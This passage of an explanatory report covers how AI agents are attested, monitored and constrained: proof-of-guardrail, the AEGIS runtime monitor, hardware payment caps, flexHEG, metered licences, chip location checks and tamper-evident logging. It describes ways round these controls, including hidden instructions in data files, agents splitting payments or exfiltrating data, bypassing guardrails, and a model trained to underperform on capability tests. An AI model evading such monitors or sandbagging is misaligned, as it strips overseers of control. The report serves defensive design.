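Bodea, Misono and colleagues (2025), in *Trusted AI Agents in the Cloud*, put a similar check on real hardware. Their system, Omega, runs on AMD processors and Nvidia's H100. Giving every agent its own confidential virtual machine would be slow, because each takes about 18 seconds to start, and AMD's hardware supports only about 500 per server. Omega therefore puts many agents in one confidential virtual machine and uses the processor's privilege levels to keep them apart:

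- **Highest level:** a small monitor that starts the system and sets up the other levels
- **Middle level:** software that manages the agents, storage and GPUs, and checks each agent's actions against a policy
- **Lowest level:** the agents and the model

An agent at the lowest level can't read or change the memory of the software that checks its actions.

Omega saves further time by measuring the hardware and its own software once and reusing the result. For each agent, it measures only what differs, such as the agent's program. It then combines the hashes of the agent, the model and any adapter (a small file that adjusts the model for a task) into one signed identity. The bank could use this identity to see which model the benefits agent had, as well as which process sent the order.

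Because the agents share a monitor and management software, a flaw in either could expose all of them. Bodea and colleagues exclude from their threat model physical attacks like those that broke AMD's and Intel's attestation in 2025. They also assume that a component will behave as measured once Omega has validated it. For a model, the main uncertainty remains, because the hash identifies the weights but doesn't show what they will lead the agent to do.

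*AgenTEE* (Abdollahi, Maheri and colleagues, 2026) describes a system that gives the agent, the model and each outside application its own confidential virtual machine. The system is meant for phones and similar devices, where these parts may come from companies that don't trust one another. Response times were less than 5.15% longer than with ordinary programs on the same device. The tests used only nine queries and two small models, and they ran on a prototype board because no commercial product has Arm's new confidential computing design yet.

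In AgenTEE, each company first verifies a virtual machine that contains only public software, then sends in its private model, prompt or code. This protects trade secrets, but the measurement is taken at the start, so it doesn't cover what the companies send in later. *Crypto x AI, AI x Crypto* (2026) notes more generally that a verifier who can't see an agent's code learns from attestation that some program ran correctly, but not whether the program is safe. The survey suggests letting an AI model inspect the secret code inside a TEE and publish only a score, though the verifier would then have to trust that model's judgement.

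### Proof-of-Guardrail

Developers can also keep an agent secret and publish only its guardrail, the software that checks the agent's messages or tool calls and can block them. *Proof-of-Guardrail in AI Agents and What (Not) to Trust from It* (Jin, Duan and colleagues, 2026), a paper from researchers at Sahara AI and the University of Southern California, describes a system for doing this. Users of an online agent normally have only the developer's word that the guardrail is running.

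The proof works as follows:

1. The developer puts a public guardrail inside a wrapper program, which handles everything that goes into and out of the agent.
2. The TEE loads the wrapper and hashes it. Call this hash *m*.
3. The developer loads the private agent into the wrapper. The hash doesn't cover the agent.
4. A user sends a message *x*. The wrapper runs the agent under the guardrail and gets a response *r*.
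5. The wrapper calculates a second hash, d = H(x, r), which ties the proof to this message and this response.
6. The TEE signs *m* and *d* together.
7. The user calculates *m* from the public code and *d* from the conversation, and compares both with the signed values.

Jin, Duan and colleagues built this for OpenClaw, an open-source agent that can use tools and chat with people online. They ran it as a bot on the messaging service Telegram, where users could ask for a proof at any time. They used Amazon's Nitro Enclaves as the TEE and tried two guardrails: Llama Guard 3, which looks for unsafe content, and Loki, which checks factual claims by searching the web.

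| Task | Without a TEE | With a TEE | Increase |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama Guard 3 check | 0.42 s | 0.55 s | 29.7% |
| Writing a response in the safety test | 2.05 s | 2.83 s | 38.0% |
| Loki check | 15.96 s | 20.41 s | 27.8% |
| Writing a response in the factuality test | 1.93 s | 2.41 s | 24.8% |

Producing a proof took another 98 milliseconds, and checking one took 5. The paper gives an average slowdown of 34%, which matches the two rows from the safety test, but the average of all four rows is 30%.

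The server running the enclave cost 19.2 cents an hour, 18.5 times the 1.04 cents for a basic server that can run OpenClaw. The enclave needs a larger machine because it keeps the guardrail's whole software environment in memory. The cost is still modest, at about $138 a month instead of $7.50.

The researchers also simulated tampering. Verification correctly failed in all 10 trials with altered guardrail code, all 100 with an altered proof and all 100 with an altered response.

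### What a guardrail proof leaves open

Jin and colleagues warn developers not to advertise the result as proof of safety, partly because guardrails make mistakes. In their tests, Llama Guard 3 caught only 54% of the unsafe content, and only 59% of what it flagged was unsafe. A user can therefore have a valid proof that the check ran and still receive an unsafe response.

A dishonest developer can also study the public guardrail and look for ways around it. The paper gives the example of a financial news agent whose developer bypasses the guardrail, gives users false advice and still presents a valid proof.

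If the private agent can run commands in the enclave, it might also attack the wrapper from inside and avoid the guardrail. Jin and colleagues suggest accepting only prompts from the developer, not executable code. They also want users to insist on guardrails that the research community has tested well, because most people can't judge a guardrail from its code.

In the experiment, the agent's model, GPT-5.1, and the model that checked the text, Llama Guard 3, both ran on outside services rather than in the TEE. The proof covered the code that sent text to Llama Guard 3 and handled its answer, but not the model that made the judgement. The wrapper can check that it has reached the genuine service, but users still have to trust that service.

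Each proof also covers only one response, so users who never ask for a proof could be talking to a second copy of the agent that lacks the guardrail.

### Checking conduct: AEGIS

*Attestation is All You Need* (Li, Niu and colleagues, 2026) describes AEGIS, a system that checks what an agent does while it is running. AEGIS is for high-performance computers, which many researchers share and where an agent usually has all of its user's permissions.

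Before a job starts, AEGIS turns the authorised task into a list of limits on which files the agent may read, which network addresses it may contact, which tools it may start and how much data it may send. The user can write the limits, choose a template or have an AI model derive them from the task description.

Monitoring software inside the operating system then records when the agent opens, reads or writes files, connects to other computers, sends data, or starts programs. Every second, the software sends a signed summary to a central verifier, which compares the actions with the limits. Depending on how serious a violation is, AEGIS can slow the agent down, cut off its access to shared storage, suspend the job, or end it and revoke the agent's credentials.

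The researchers tested four attacks:

- hidden instructions in a shared data file
- hidden instructions that another user's job left in a temporary folder
- a compromised tool
- two agents passing data to each other through shared storage to get it out

AEGIS detected each attack in all three trials, after about half a second. The agents had sent between 50 and 519 bytes by then. The delay follows from the test design, in which the attacks began halfway through each one-second interval.

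On recordings of the same attacks, three simpler defences each caught two of the four, and another caught none. AEGIS also raised no alerts on 42 legitimate actions. This is encouraging, but the sample is small. Even if the 42 actions were a random sample of normal work, the false-alarm rate could be as high as about 7%.

Further tests suggest AEGIS may be closely fitted to these attacks. When the researchers turned off any one of four specialised checks, exactly one attack got through. With all four off, AEGIS detected nothing. A new kind of attack might therefore need a new check.

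Li and colleagues acknowledge that AEGIS is only as good as its list of limits and that it responds only after a violation has begun. A half-second response may be fast enough to stop someone from copying a large research dataset, but a payment order easily fits into 500 bytes and could be sent in that time. The design also assumes that the operating system and the monitoring software are trustworthy. Despite the word "attestation" in its title, the paper does not describe a hardware key that would prove this to an outsider.

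AEGIS would also be poorly suited to checking payments. It could detect that the benefits agent connected to the bank and sent a few hundred bytes, but not the amount or the recipient. The policy gateway can check both.

### When the approved agent pays a false claim

Even all four kinds of attestation together would not stop the claimant who forges a payslip and collects 480 euros. The agent believes the payslip, nobody has tampered with anything, and every check gives the correct result:

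- **Identity:** the order came from the benefits agent's own process.
- **Configuration:** the model, system prompt and tools match the approved hashes.
- **Safeguard:** the approved guardrail ran and found no hidden instructions or unsafe content.
- **Conduct:** the agent read only the claims in its queue and paid a registered account less than 500 euros.

The office has still lost 480 euros. To conclude that the agent is behaving acceptably, the office needs to know both that the approved agent is running and that it handles claims like this one well. No signature can establish how well the agent handles claims, so the office has to test it.

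Attestation makes the test results more useful because it shows that the tested version is the one in use. If the agent accepted 10 of 200 forged payslips in a test, the office can expect it to accept roughly 5% of similar forgeries in actual use. If the office can't verify the version, it may be relying on results for a different agent.

That 5% may not hold if claimants share a forged template that works, because the agent may accept nearly every copy. Attestation would not reveal the problem, because an unchanged agent has the same weakness every night.

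The same distinction matters for Article 15 of the EU's AI Act. Attestation could help the office show resistance to tampering, but the office would need test results and a record of the agent's mistakes to show accuracy.

### How much an attested guardrail helps

A defender of attestation could reply that the office only needs to prove that a good guardrail checks each payment, not predict everything the agent might do. This is reasonable, but how well it works depends on the guardrail.

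Attestation works best for guardrails that enforce fixed rules. If a guardrail rejects every order above 500 euros, a reviewer can confirm this from its code. Proof that the guardrail ran on a particular order is then strong evidence that the order was within the limit, even if the model's reasoning was poor.

A guardrail that relies on judgement gives much weaker assurance. In tests by Jin and colleagues, Loki caught 81% of false statements, and 71% of the statements it flagged were false. For every 100 false benefit claims, a check with the same results would miss 19 and also flag about 33 honest claims, which staff would have to review before paying the claimants. If the guardrail is public, dishonest claimants could evade it more often than these averages suggest, because they could test forgeries on their own copy until one passed.

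The guardrail also needs the right information. A check that reads only the payslip can't reliably establish whether the claimant earned that amount. A guardrail that compares the payslip with tax records has a much better chance, and forgers gain little from practising against it because they can't change the records. An attested wrapper could also show that it contacted the tax office's real server. The check would still depend on the tax records being correct and up to date.

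With an attested guardrail, the office can therefore test how well one check catches the errors that cost money or deny people benefits, instead of judging everything the agent might do. As with the policy gateway, this helps only if every payment must go through the guardrail. Otherwise the office may find only that the proof for a payment is missing.

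## Limits that hardware can enforce on an agent

With attestation, the benefits office can discover that a payment bypassed the guardrail, but the bank may already have sent the money. A hardware-enforced constraint, by contrast, is a limit that a chip applies before an action takes effect and that other software on the operator's machine can't remove.

Monitoring records an action or raises an alarm but does not block the action. A software rule can block it, but only while the software stays intact. An intruder who controls the server can change the office's 500-euro limit if it is a line in a settings file. But the intruder cannot produce a valid order for 5,000 euros if a separate chip stores both the limit and the signing key that the bank requires.

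### Three conditions for a hardware limit

A chip enforces a limit in two steps. It compares a value with the limit, and if the value is too high, it withholds something the action needs, such as a signature, a network connection or computing power. The chip has to measure the value itself, because an agent that supplies the value can supply a false one. The comparison also needs a rule that a program can apply without judgement. And withholding something has no effect if the agent can get it elsewhere. This gives three conditions:

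1. The hardware can observe the quantity that the rule limits.
2. Every route to the action passes through the hardware.
3. The rule is mechanical, meaning a calculation on values that the hardware observes.

A prepaid electricity meter meets all three conditions. It counts kilowatt-hours, all the household's power flows through it, and it cuts the supply when the credit runs out. If the household runs a cable from a neighbour's socket, the second condition fails. No meter could enforce a rule against wasting electricity, because it can't calculate what counts as waste.

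The table applies the conditions to four designs. An accelerator is a chip for AI calculations, such as a GPU.

| Design | What it can observe | A way around it | A mechanical rule | Status |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Module that holds the payment key | Amount and account in each order | A bank that accepts unsigned orders | No order above 500 euros | Shipping, though the payment rule needs custom code |
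| Network filter on a separate processor | Destination and volume of data | A second connection | Only listed destinations | Shipping |
| Accelerator with a metered licence | Operations and running time | Chips that need no licence | Stop when the budget runs out | Proposal |
| Chip that reports its location | Delay of signals | Remote use from another country | No use outside approved countries | Reporting is shipping; blocking is a proposal |

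### A module that holds the payment key

Banks have long kept signing keys in hardware security modules, devices that sign data without releasing the key. Many erase their keys if someone tries to open them, and some can run a customer's own code next to the key. The benefits office could use one as follows:

1. The policy gateway sends the module a complete payment order.
2. The module reads the amount from the order and compares it with 500 euros.
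3. If the amount is within the limit, the module adds a serial number and signs the order.
4. The bank checks the signature and rejects any serial number it has already seen.

The module has to read the order itself, because a hash doesn't show whether the order was for 50 euros or 50,000. Many modules, however, sign any hash that an authorised program sends them. For larger sums, the module could require a second signature from a clerk's smart card.

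The 500-euro cap meets all three conditions if the bank cooperates. The amount is a number in the order, the bank pays only orders that the module has signed, and the rule is a single comparison. The cap would hold even if hidden text in a claim completely misled the model.

#### Why splitting a payment defeats the cap

The module described above checks that each order is for 500 euros or less, so if the agent split a claim of 1,500 euros into three orders of 500, the module would sign all three. The first condition fails because the office wants to limit the total for the claim, and the module observes only single payments.

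The module could instead keep a running total *T* for each claim and sign only if *T* + *a* ≤ 500. The first order passes because 0 + 500 = 500. The second would bring the total to 1,000, so the module doesn't sign it. The agent might then put a different claim number on the second order. To prevent this, the module could accept only claim numbers signed by the office's intake system, which the agent can't control. The module also has to store the totals where nobody can reset them by restarting it or restoring an old backup.

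A limit on total nightly payments would be simpler and would need no claim numbers. If the limit is 60,000 euros, the office can lose at most that amount in a night, however badly the agent reasons. But on a busy night, honest claimants at the end of the queue would have to wait until a clerk raised the limit.

#### Why "pay only eligible people" is different

Eligibility depends on facts the module can't observe, such as a claimant's income, household and place of residence. Some of the legal tests also require judgement, such as deciding whether two people who share a flat are a couple. The rule therefore fails the first condition and, in many cases, the third.

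The office could give the module a narrower rule, to pay only claims that carry a clerk's signature confirming eligibility. The module can enforce this rule, but it checks only that the signature is there, not whether the claimant is eligible. If the clerk accepted a forged payslip, the module will still sign the payment. The same is true if the signature comes from another AI model.

### Network filtering on a separate processor

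Some network cards have their own processor and memory. Cloud companies use them to control a rented server's traffic from outside its operating system, so an agent that takes over the operating system still can't change the list of permitted destinations.

A network card can also count the data leaving a server and cap the daily total. Suppose a model's weights take up 1,000 gigabytes and the card lets out 2 gigabytes a day. An agent would need 500 days to copy the weights to another computer. The cap wouldn't stop a wrong payment, because a payment order is so small. If the server encrypts the order, the card can't read the amount either.

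The second condition is hard to meet because servers often have more than one connection, such as a separate port for remote maintenance. An agent might also send data to a permitted computer that forwards it elsewhere. The operator has to close or filter each of these routes, and the card can't show whether the operator has found them all.

### Flexible hardware-enabled guarantees

A similar filter could sit directly in front of the AI chip. *Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees for AI Compute* (Petrie, Aarne and colleagues, 2025), a study for the British research funding agency ARIA, proposes a design called flexHEG. A tamper-proof enclosure holds the AI chip, its memory and a second chip called the guarantee processor. All data and instructions to and from the AI chip pass through the guarantee processor, which can check them against a set of rules and block the AI chip from operating.

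The design addresses the second condition more directly than a network card does, because the enclosure leaves no other way to reach the chip. If someone tries to open the enclosure, a separate circuit erases the secret keys. The owner could also choose a version that destroys the AI chip by blowing microscopic fuses.

Petrie and colleagues were thinking more about agreements between states than about individual agents. Two governments might agree to cap the number of arithmetic operations used to train any model. The guarantee processors could add up the operations across many chips and confirm that the total was below the limit, without revealing the exact figure or how the model worked. They could also restrict a model to approved chips with certain safeguards in place.

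The third condition limits what these rules can achieve. A guarantee processor could require a test of a model's abilities during training and automatically stop the training if the score was too high. But a developer might train the model to do badly on the test, and the score would then no longer measure the abilities the governments wanted to limit. Petrie and colleagues call this a very difficult open problem.

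FlexHEG is still a proposal. Petrie and colleagues are confident that some version is feasible, but they expect early versions to be less secure and to support only simpler rules. *Technical Options for Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees* (Petrie and Aarne, 2025) considers versions that would need fewer changes to the chip: retrofitting existing hardware, changing only the firmware, or having the network controller enforce the rules.

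### Metered licences

An accelerator could also require a signed licence and count down a budget as it works. *Resourced Authority* (Chandra, Gujar and Ghalme, 2026) models this mathematically for AI agents. Each licence specifies an AI model, a computing budget, a period of validity and a policy. The chip checks the signature, deducts each calculation from the budget and stops when the budget runs out or the licence expires. It can do this without a network connection. A slower process outside the chip decides whether to issue the next licence.

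In the model, the people whom the agent affects make that decision. They pay contributions for or against letting it run, in a special currency that the agent can't hold. The system adds up each side by taking the square root of every contribution, summing the roots and squaring the result:

S = (√c₁ + √c₂ + … )²

Five supporters who contribute 4 units each therefore count for (2 + 2 + 2 + 2 + 2)² = 100, while a single opponent who contributes 36 units counts for 36. The opponent loses despite spending more than the five supporters combined, because the formula favours broad support over wealth.

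The budget in the licence is then:

β = D × min(Γ, ρ)

Here D is 1 if the agent has approval and 0 if it doesn't, ρ is the amount of computing that the agent's net support would earn, and Γ is a safety ceiling. Suppose the ceiling for the benefits agent is 5 million tokens a night (tokens are the word fragments that a model reads and writes). The licence allows 3 million tokens if the agent's support would earn 3 million, but only 5 million if it would earn 8 million. The office can renew the licence every night, but the budget can't exceed the ceiling, however much support the agent has.

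Chandra and colleagues write that this ceiling holds "in silicon", but they assign it to the programmable part of a flexHEG chip, which Petrie and colleagues designed so that its rules can change. If the manufacturer built the ceiling into the circuits, no operator could raise it, but nobody could lower it if the model turned out to be more dangerous than expected. If the ceiling is in firmware, whoever signs the firmware can raise or lower it.

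The model doesn't specify some details that a working system would need. For example, the licence has no separate field for the chip's identity. Unless the policy names a particular chip, an operator could load the same licence on 100 chips and get 100 times the budget. The chip also needs to keep a record of which licences it has used up. Expiry dates are harder to enforce than budgets because the chip may have no trustworthy clock.

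#### Why the budget must be in units the hardware can count

The budget has to be in a unit the hardware can measure, or the chip can't detect when the agent has used it up. Chandra and colleagues suggest arithmetic operations, tokens, running time or the number of tool calls. A GPU can measure operations and running time fairly directly, but it depends on trusted software to identify tokens and tool calls so they can be counted.

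None of these units measures harm. If the benefits agent needs about 5,000 tokens per claim, a budget of 5 million tokens covers 1,000 claims, and the agent could wrongly approve all of them. Approving a forged payslip takes about as many tokens as approving a genuine one. The model therefore separates facts, such as how much computing the agent used, from questions of meaning, such as whether anyone came to harm. Hardware can attest to the facts, but questions of meaning need an audit or something like a court, with a right of appeal.

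Chandra and colleagues rate delivering public benefits as only a medium fit for their scheme. The affected community is easy to define, and its members disagree about what the agent should do. But some of the harm is hard to reverse, computing power only partly determines how much the agent can do, and outsiders can only partly verify the results. The largest unsolved problem is that an agent might persuade or deceive the people who set its budget. The scheme is a formal model with no prototype.

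### Chips that report their location

A nearby computer can estimate how far away a chip is by sending it a random number and timing the signed reply. A signal in optical fibre covers about 200 kilometres per millisecond and has to travel both ways, so a chip whose reply arrives after 3 milliseconds is at most about 300 kilometres away. The operator can make the chip seem farther away by delaying the reply, but can't make the signal travel faster. The method works only if the signing key can't be copied out of the chip. An operator with a copy could use a computer close to the one sending the number to answer for a chip on another continent.

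Nvidia already offers a tool called Fleet Intelligence, which data centres use by installing a small program on their servers. According to PC Guide, the tool estimates each GPU's location from the delay in its communication with Nvidia's servers. This is about as accurate as guessing a location from an internet address. Voltgrid News' *NVIDIA Location Verification for Non-US Neoclouds; Tool Covers 100K GPUs* (2026) cites an estimate by CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, that location checks are accurate to about 20 miles at best. That is usually enough to tell whether a GPU is in Malaysia or China, but not which of two neighbouring data centres it is in.

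On 30 November 2026 Nvidia announced that it would require neoclouds (cloud companies that specialise in renting out GPUs) outside the United States to use the tool. More than 100,000 GPUs are already covered, but Nvidia gave no start date for the requirement. It also plans physical inspections after delivery, though TechRadar's *Buying Nvidia GPUs overseas now comes with new strict guidelines attached* notes that the company hasn't disclosed any penalties for customers who don't comply.

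Fleet Intelligence monitors GPUs but doesn't constrain them. TechSpot reports that it can't disable a GPU or change how it works, so a smuggled chip would keep running. For location to be a constraint, the chip would have to stop running unless a trusted computer nearby had recently confirmed where it was. Petrie and colleagues list this as a possible use of flexHEG.

Even an accurate location doesn't show who is using the chip. A company in China can rent a GPU in Malaysia over the internet, and the GPU will correctly report that it is in Malaysia.

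### The Chip Security Act

The US Congress may soon require some form of location check for exported AI chips through the Chip Security Act. In early December 2026, Eastland reported in *US Congress moves closer to tougher curbs on Nvidia, chip sales* that congressional leaders had agreed to include the Act in the annual defence bill with minimal changes, according to unnamed people familiar with the talks. Congress still had to pass that bill, as it has every year for half a century.

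The proposal has become less strict since its introduction. As introduced in the U.S. House of Representatives, the *Chip Security Act* (2025) would have given the Commerce Department 180 days to require location verification on the chips themselves. The House Foreign Affairs Committee approved a revised version 42–0 in March 2026. ZDNet Korea's *칩 보안법, 美하원 외교위 통과...엔비디아·AMD에 '밀수방지' 의무화* (2026) describes that version as light regulation that doesn't force companies to build in location tracking or remote shut-off.

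In June the bill's House sponsor, Huizenga (2026), in *Amendment to Rules Comm. Print 119–33*, offered a text for the defence bill. It gives the department a year to require a "chip security mechanism" on exported data-centre chips. Any of these could qualify:

- periodic inspections or inventories at the customer's site
- periodic statements by a reliable company that all its chips are accounted for
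- location checks that time a signal to a trusted server
- other methods that the department considers convincing

A company might therefore comply without any new function on the chip. The text also says that nothing in it directs the department to require a kill switch, a geographical lock or physical changes for location checks. It doesn't prohibit these measures, but the department would have to decide on them itself. The March version said the final rule must make companies report chips that fail a check, while the June text says only that the rule "may" do so.

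Critics also think the inspections are too weak. *Basic Problems With the Chip Security Act* (Rehman, 2026) points out that "periodic" inspections needn't be unannounced, so a company could move chips before the inspectors arrive. Rehman says she has no legal background, but her point is sound, and the department could address it in its regulations.

The act covers where certain chips are and would not limit what an AI agent does. The June text excludes ordinary processors and any chip in the United States. If the benefits office's cloud company rented out exported GPUs, the company might have to account for them, but the rules for paying claims would stay the same.

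### Objections to control on the chip

Whoever can sign licences decides which agents may run. Chandra and colleagues treat custody of the signing key as a basic trust assumption of their scheme. They suggest giving the key to a regulator or an independent custodian, or dividing it among representatives of the people affected. If signing takes any three of five holders, a thief who steals two shares can't issue a licence, and the system still works when two holders are absent. Someone still has to choose the holders. For flexHEG, the group that sets the rules could range from the chip's owner to a quorum of states.

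The benefits office has the same problem on a smaller scale. If the head of payments can raise the module's limit alone, the limit constrains the agent but not the office. The module could also require the audit office's signature for any change.

A government, a manufacturer or an attacker could also use the controls to shut down computers remotely. Petrie and colleagues say nobody could trigger flexHEG's tamper response from a distance, because its circuit is separate from the guarantee processor. They also list "irrevocably allowed workloads" among the possible basic rules. But their design may require a firmware update about every three months and block the chip if it doesn't receive one. In that case, anyone able to withhold the updates could disable the chip within about three months.

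Licences involve a similar trade-off. An agent with a valid licence can keep working even if the licensing authority is offline or hostile, but the authority can't stop a dangerous agent until the licence's budget or period runs out. Short licences give the authority faster control but make the operator more dependent on it. Chandra and colleagues want a halt to be a pause with a proper review rather than an instant kill switch. That protects operators against arbitrary decisions, but it makes licences too slow for emergencies. An operator that needs to stop an agent within seconds has to cut off its credentials or network access instead.

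The Center for Cybersecurity Policy objects that location features would add vulnerabilities to the chips Congress wants to protect. To address this, the June text directs the department to give priority to cybersecurity and confidentiality risks when it considers stricter mechanisms. Petrie and colleagues would publish their whole design so that outsiders could look for flaws. Neither measure removes the risk, because every added function means more code that could contain flaws.

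Cost and feasibility are also disputed. In March 2026 the Semiconductor Industry Association, to which Nvidia belongs, called the act's tracking requirements "new, untested, and potentially infeasible". Newsroom America's *Nvidia Privately Told Lawmaker Chip Tracking Is Feasible, Despite Industry Group's Doubts* (2026) relays an interview in which Representative Bill Foster, a cosponsor, said Nvidia's staff had privately told him they could do the tracking. Nvidia didn't confirm this, and Foster has nothing in writing. However, Nvidia's decision to require Fleet Intelligence abroad makes it difficult to argue that basic location checks are infeasible. *Nvidia To Use Fleet Intelligence Tool To Combat GPU Smuggling* (Martin, 2026) reports that the tool is free. The cost of a flexHEG enclosure is much less clear. The June text would let the Commerce Department waive the act's requirements if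 they placed an undue burden on American competitiveness and if export-control powers had not solved the problem.

Privacy is a concern because a guarantee processor has access to everything that enters and leaves the AI chip, which in the benefits office would include claimants' files. Petrie and colleagues answer that the processor would encrypt the data and release only general statements, such as "the total was below the limit." Both protections depend on the firmware, so whoever controls its updates also controls how much information gets out. The payment module poses much less privacy risk because it needs only each order's details and a claim number, most of which the bank receives anyway.

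## Traceability: what must be recorded and how tampering is detected

Suppose a claimant complains in June that the benefits office wrongly refused her claim in March. The office has to find out what its agent did on the night of the refusal, and it can do so only from records made at the time. The payment module from the previous section can't help, because it only blocks payments that are too large.

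Logging means recording events, such as tool calls, as they happen. Traceability is the ability to reconstruct what an agent did, on whose authority and with what result. An explanation gives the reasons for a decision. An office that uses an agent to decide claims might log 10,000 tool calls a night and still be unable to trace a refusal, because the entries contain no claim numbers. Even if it could trace every step, from opening the payslip to sending the refusal letter, it might not learn why the agent refused the claim.

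Many models write out their reasoning before they answer, and the harness can save this text, called a reasoning trace. Investigators find these traces useful, but the model generates them the same way as any other text, and they may omit what actually influenced the decision. The claimant is better served by a reason that someone can check against her file, for instance that her declared income was 200 euros above the limit.

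### Logging under the AI Act

Article 12 of the AI Act, which will apply to the benefits agent from December 2027, requires high-risk systems to be able to record events automatically throughout their life. The European Commission's *Article 12* ties the required level of traceability to the system's purpose. The logs must help people identify risks and substantial changes, let the provider monitor the system after release, and let the deployer monitor its operation.

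These purposes need different records. The appliedAI Institute's *Record-Keeping* recommends logging each use of the model to find inputs that cause unwanted behaviour and to notice when performance drifts. It also recommends identifying each version of the training data so engineers can trace a fault to its source.

For a benefits agent, Article 12 doesn't prescribe any log fields or require a log that reveals tampering. The Act requires specific fields only for remote biometric identification, such as recognising faces in a crowd. Those four fields include the reference database that the system searched and the people who oversaw it. Some compliance guides make Article 12 look more specific than it is. BAUER GROUP's *Record-Keeping*, for example, lists the four fields as minimum requirements.

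Two other articles set the retention periods. Article 19 (artificialintelligenceact.eu, *Article 19*) requires providers to keep the automatic logs they control for a period that suits the system's purpose, and for at least six months. Article 26(6) sets the same minimum for deployers. An office that builds its own agent has both duties. If the agent uses a commercial model over the internet, the model's developer may have some of the relevant logs, so the office needs a contract that gives it access to them.

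| Source | Who keeps what | How long |
|---|---|---|
| AI Act, Article 19 | Provider: automatic logs | At least 6 months |
| AI Act, Article 26(6) | Deployer: automatic logs | At least 6 months |
| AI Act, Article 18 | Provider: technical documentation | 10 years after release |
| US federal baseline | Agencies: security logs | 6 months searchable, 1 year retrievable |

The last row comes from Help Net Security's *CISA's logging guidance works beyond government*. The ten-year rule covers documents about the system's design, so it doesn't oblige the office to keep a record of each payment for ten years, and neither does the phrase "lifetime of the system" in Article 12. According to a guide by Flux Point Studios, a software vendor, a system's lifetime runs until the operator takes it out of service, even if a supplier's contract ends or a database moves first. The system has to be able to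 record events throughout its lifetime, but the operator may delete old entries once their retention period is over.

### Practice 5 and NIST's plans

The fifth of the ten voluntary practices that three US agencies published in October 2026 recommends recording more. According to the National Law Review, it calls for time-stamped, tamper-resistant logs that let investigators reconstruct an agent's full course of action, including its tool calls and reasoning traces. After an incident, operators should also preserve the model's weights, the test environment, network logs and rejected tool calls as needed for the investigation. People should verify the key facts, and any AI model that helps check them should come from a different model family.

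Rejected calls matter because a list of completed payments can look harmless. If the gateway refused three orders of 5,000 euros before the agent sent ten orders of 500, an investigator would learn much more from the refusals than from the payments.

NIST's general guide to managing logs, Special Publication 800-92, dates from 2006, before AI agents. NIST Internal Report 8621, which summarises a workshop in May 2026, describes plans to examine how logging should change. MeriTalk reports that this work may lead to an updated guide or to additional material on model lifecycle events, the origin of data and forensic evidence. NIST has set no deadlines.

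One reason for the revision is that investigators often can't reproduce what an agent did. ExecutiveGov's *NIST Identifies AI Incident Response and Security Gaps* notes that AI systems may produce different outputs under similar conditions. Workshop participants therefore asked for better preservation of evidence, traceability across several agents working together, and records of activity that network monitoring misses.

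### One payment record

The following record would let an auditor trace a payment of 480 euros. The last column shows who supplies each value, which the auditor will need to know when deciding which values to believe.

| Field | Example | Supplied by |
|---|---|---|
| Number and time | 004217, 14 March, 02:14:07 | Gateway |
| Agent | Benefits agent, with its public key | Gateway, from the agent's certificate |
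| Delegation | Head of payments to benefits agent: up to 500 euros per claim, until 6 a.m. | Authorisation server, in a signed token |
| Onward delegation | Benefits agent to document-reading agent: read claim 7731 only | Authorisation server, in a signed token |
| Material read | Hashes of the claim form and payslip | Harness |
| Reason given | Income below the limit | Model |
| Request | Pay 480 euros on claim 7731 to its registered account | Agent |
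| Rules applied | Hash of the gateway's rule file | Gateway |
| Decision | Allowed, no clerk required, total for this claim 480 euros | Gateway |
| Software state | Reference to that night's attestation result | Verifier |
| Result | Payment reference | Bank |

*Provable Authority* (2026), a paper on a commercial protocol from ChainIT, proposes recording similar information: who acted, on whose authority, what that authority covered, which rules and evidence applied, and what happened. Sharif's draft framework for agent identity also requires that outsiders be able to verify the evidence independently.

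The delegation fields should contain the signed tokens or point to stored copies. If they held only a typed name, anyone who could write to the log could claim the authority of the head of payments. With the tokens, the auditor can start from the payment, confirm that the agent's authority was valid at 2:14 a.m., and find the person who granted it. The onward delegation token shows that the document reader was not authorized to make payments.

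A valid token doesn't show that the agent obeyed its limits. A draft specification submitted to the IETF (2026) warns against treating an agent's declared scope as evidence that it stayed within that scope. To check this, an auditor has to compare the request with the delegation, so the record needs to include both.

### How a hash chain reveals changes

An office employee who can edit the log could change 480 euros to 80. A hash chain makes such a change visible by including the hash of all earlier records in each new hash:

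h_i = H(h_(i−1) || r_i)

Here r_i is record number i, and h_(i−1) is the hash stored with the previous record. The other symbols mean the same as in the formula for a security chip's measurement register, which uses the same calculation.

The toy hash function from the attestation section can show this too. The chain starts at 000, and each record contains only an amount.

| Record | Original amount | Original hash | Altered amount | Recalculated hash |
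|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 120 | 845 | 120 | 845 |
| 2 | 480 | 173 | 080 | 364 |
| 3 | 305 | 788 | 305 | 811 |

If the employee changes the amount in record 2 but leaves the stored hashes alone, an auditor who recalculates the chain gets 364 where the log has 173. The same check shows whether someone has moved a record or removed one from the middle of the log.

### Why an outsider needs the latest hash

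The employee could also recalculate every hash after the change. The log would then contain 845, 364 and 811, which match the altered records. Anyone with write access to a log file can change its earlier entries, which a security chip's register doesn't allow. Deleting record 3 is even easier, because the remaining chain ends at 173 and has no errors.

The office therefore has to send the latest hash and the number of records to someone it doesn't control. If the audit office already holds "3 records, 788", neither a chain ending in 811 nor a chain of two records will match. A SHA-256 hash is only 32 bytes, so sending one every hour takes almost no bandwidth or storage. The audit office should return a signed, timestamped receipt so that neither side can later dispute what the audit office received.

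Anything the office writes after its last deposit can still be changed. Daily deposits could give an employee almost 24 hours to rewrite a record, while hourly deposits would allow at most an hour. The recipient also has to be independent in practice. A second server under the same administrator offers little protection, since that person could change both copies.

Publishing the hash widely makes it harder for the office to show different versions of its log to different inspectors. In the 1990s the company Surety began printing hashes in the classified pages of The New York Times. *Trust Without Trusting* (2026) describes a newer approach, in which both parties to an interaction sign a record of it and a public blockchain stores a hash that covers many records.

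### Proving one record with a Merkle tree

A hash chain is inconvenient for checking a single payment. An auditor who has only the latest hash would need the hash before that payment and every record after it, which could mean reading thousands of other people's claims.

A Merkle tree avoids this by hashing records in pairs. With eight records, the office first hashes each one. It then hashes the results two at a time, which gives four hashes, then two, and finally one, called the root. The office lodges the root with the audit office. To prove later that record 3 belongs to the tree, it supplies the record and three hashes, and the auditor proceeds as follows:

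1. Hash record 3 and combine the result with the hash of record 4.
2. Combine that with the hash covering records 1 and 2.
3. Combine that with the hash covering records 5 to 8.
4. Compare the result with the lodged root.

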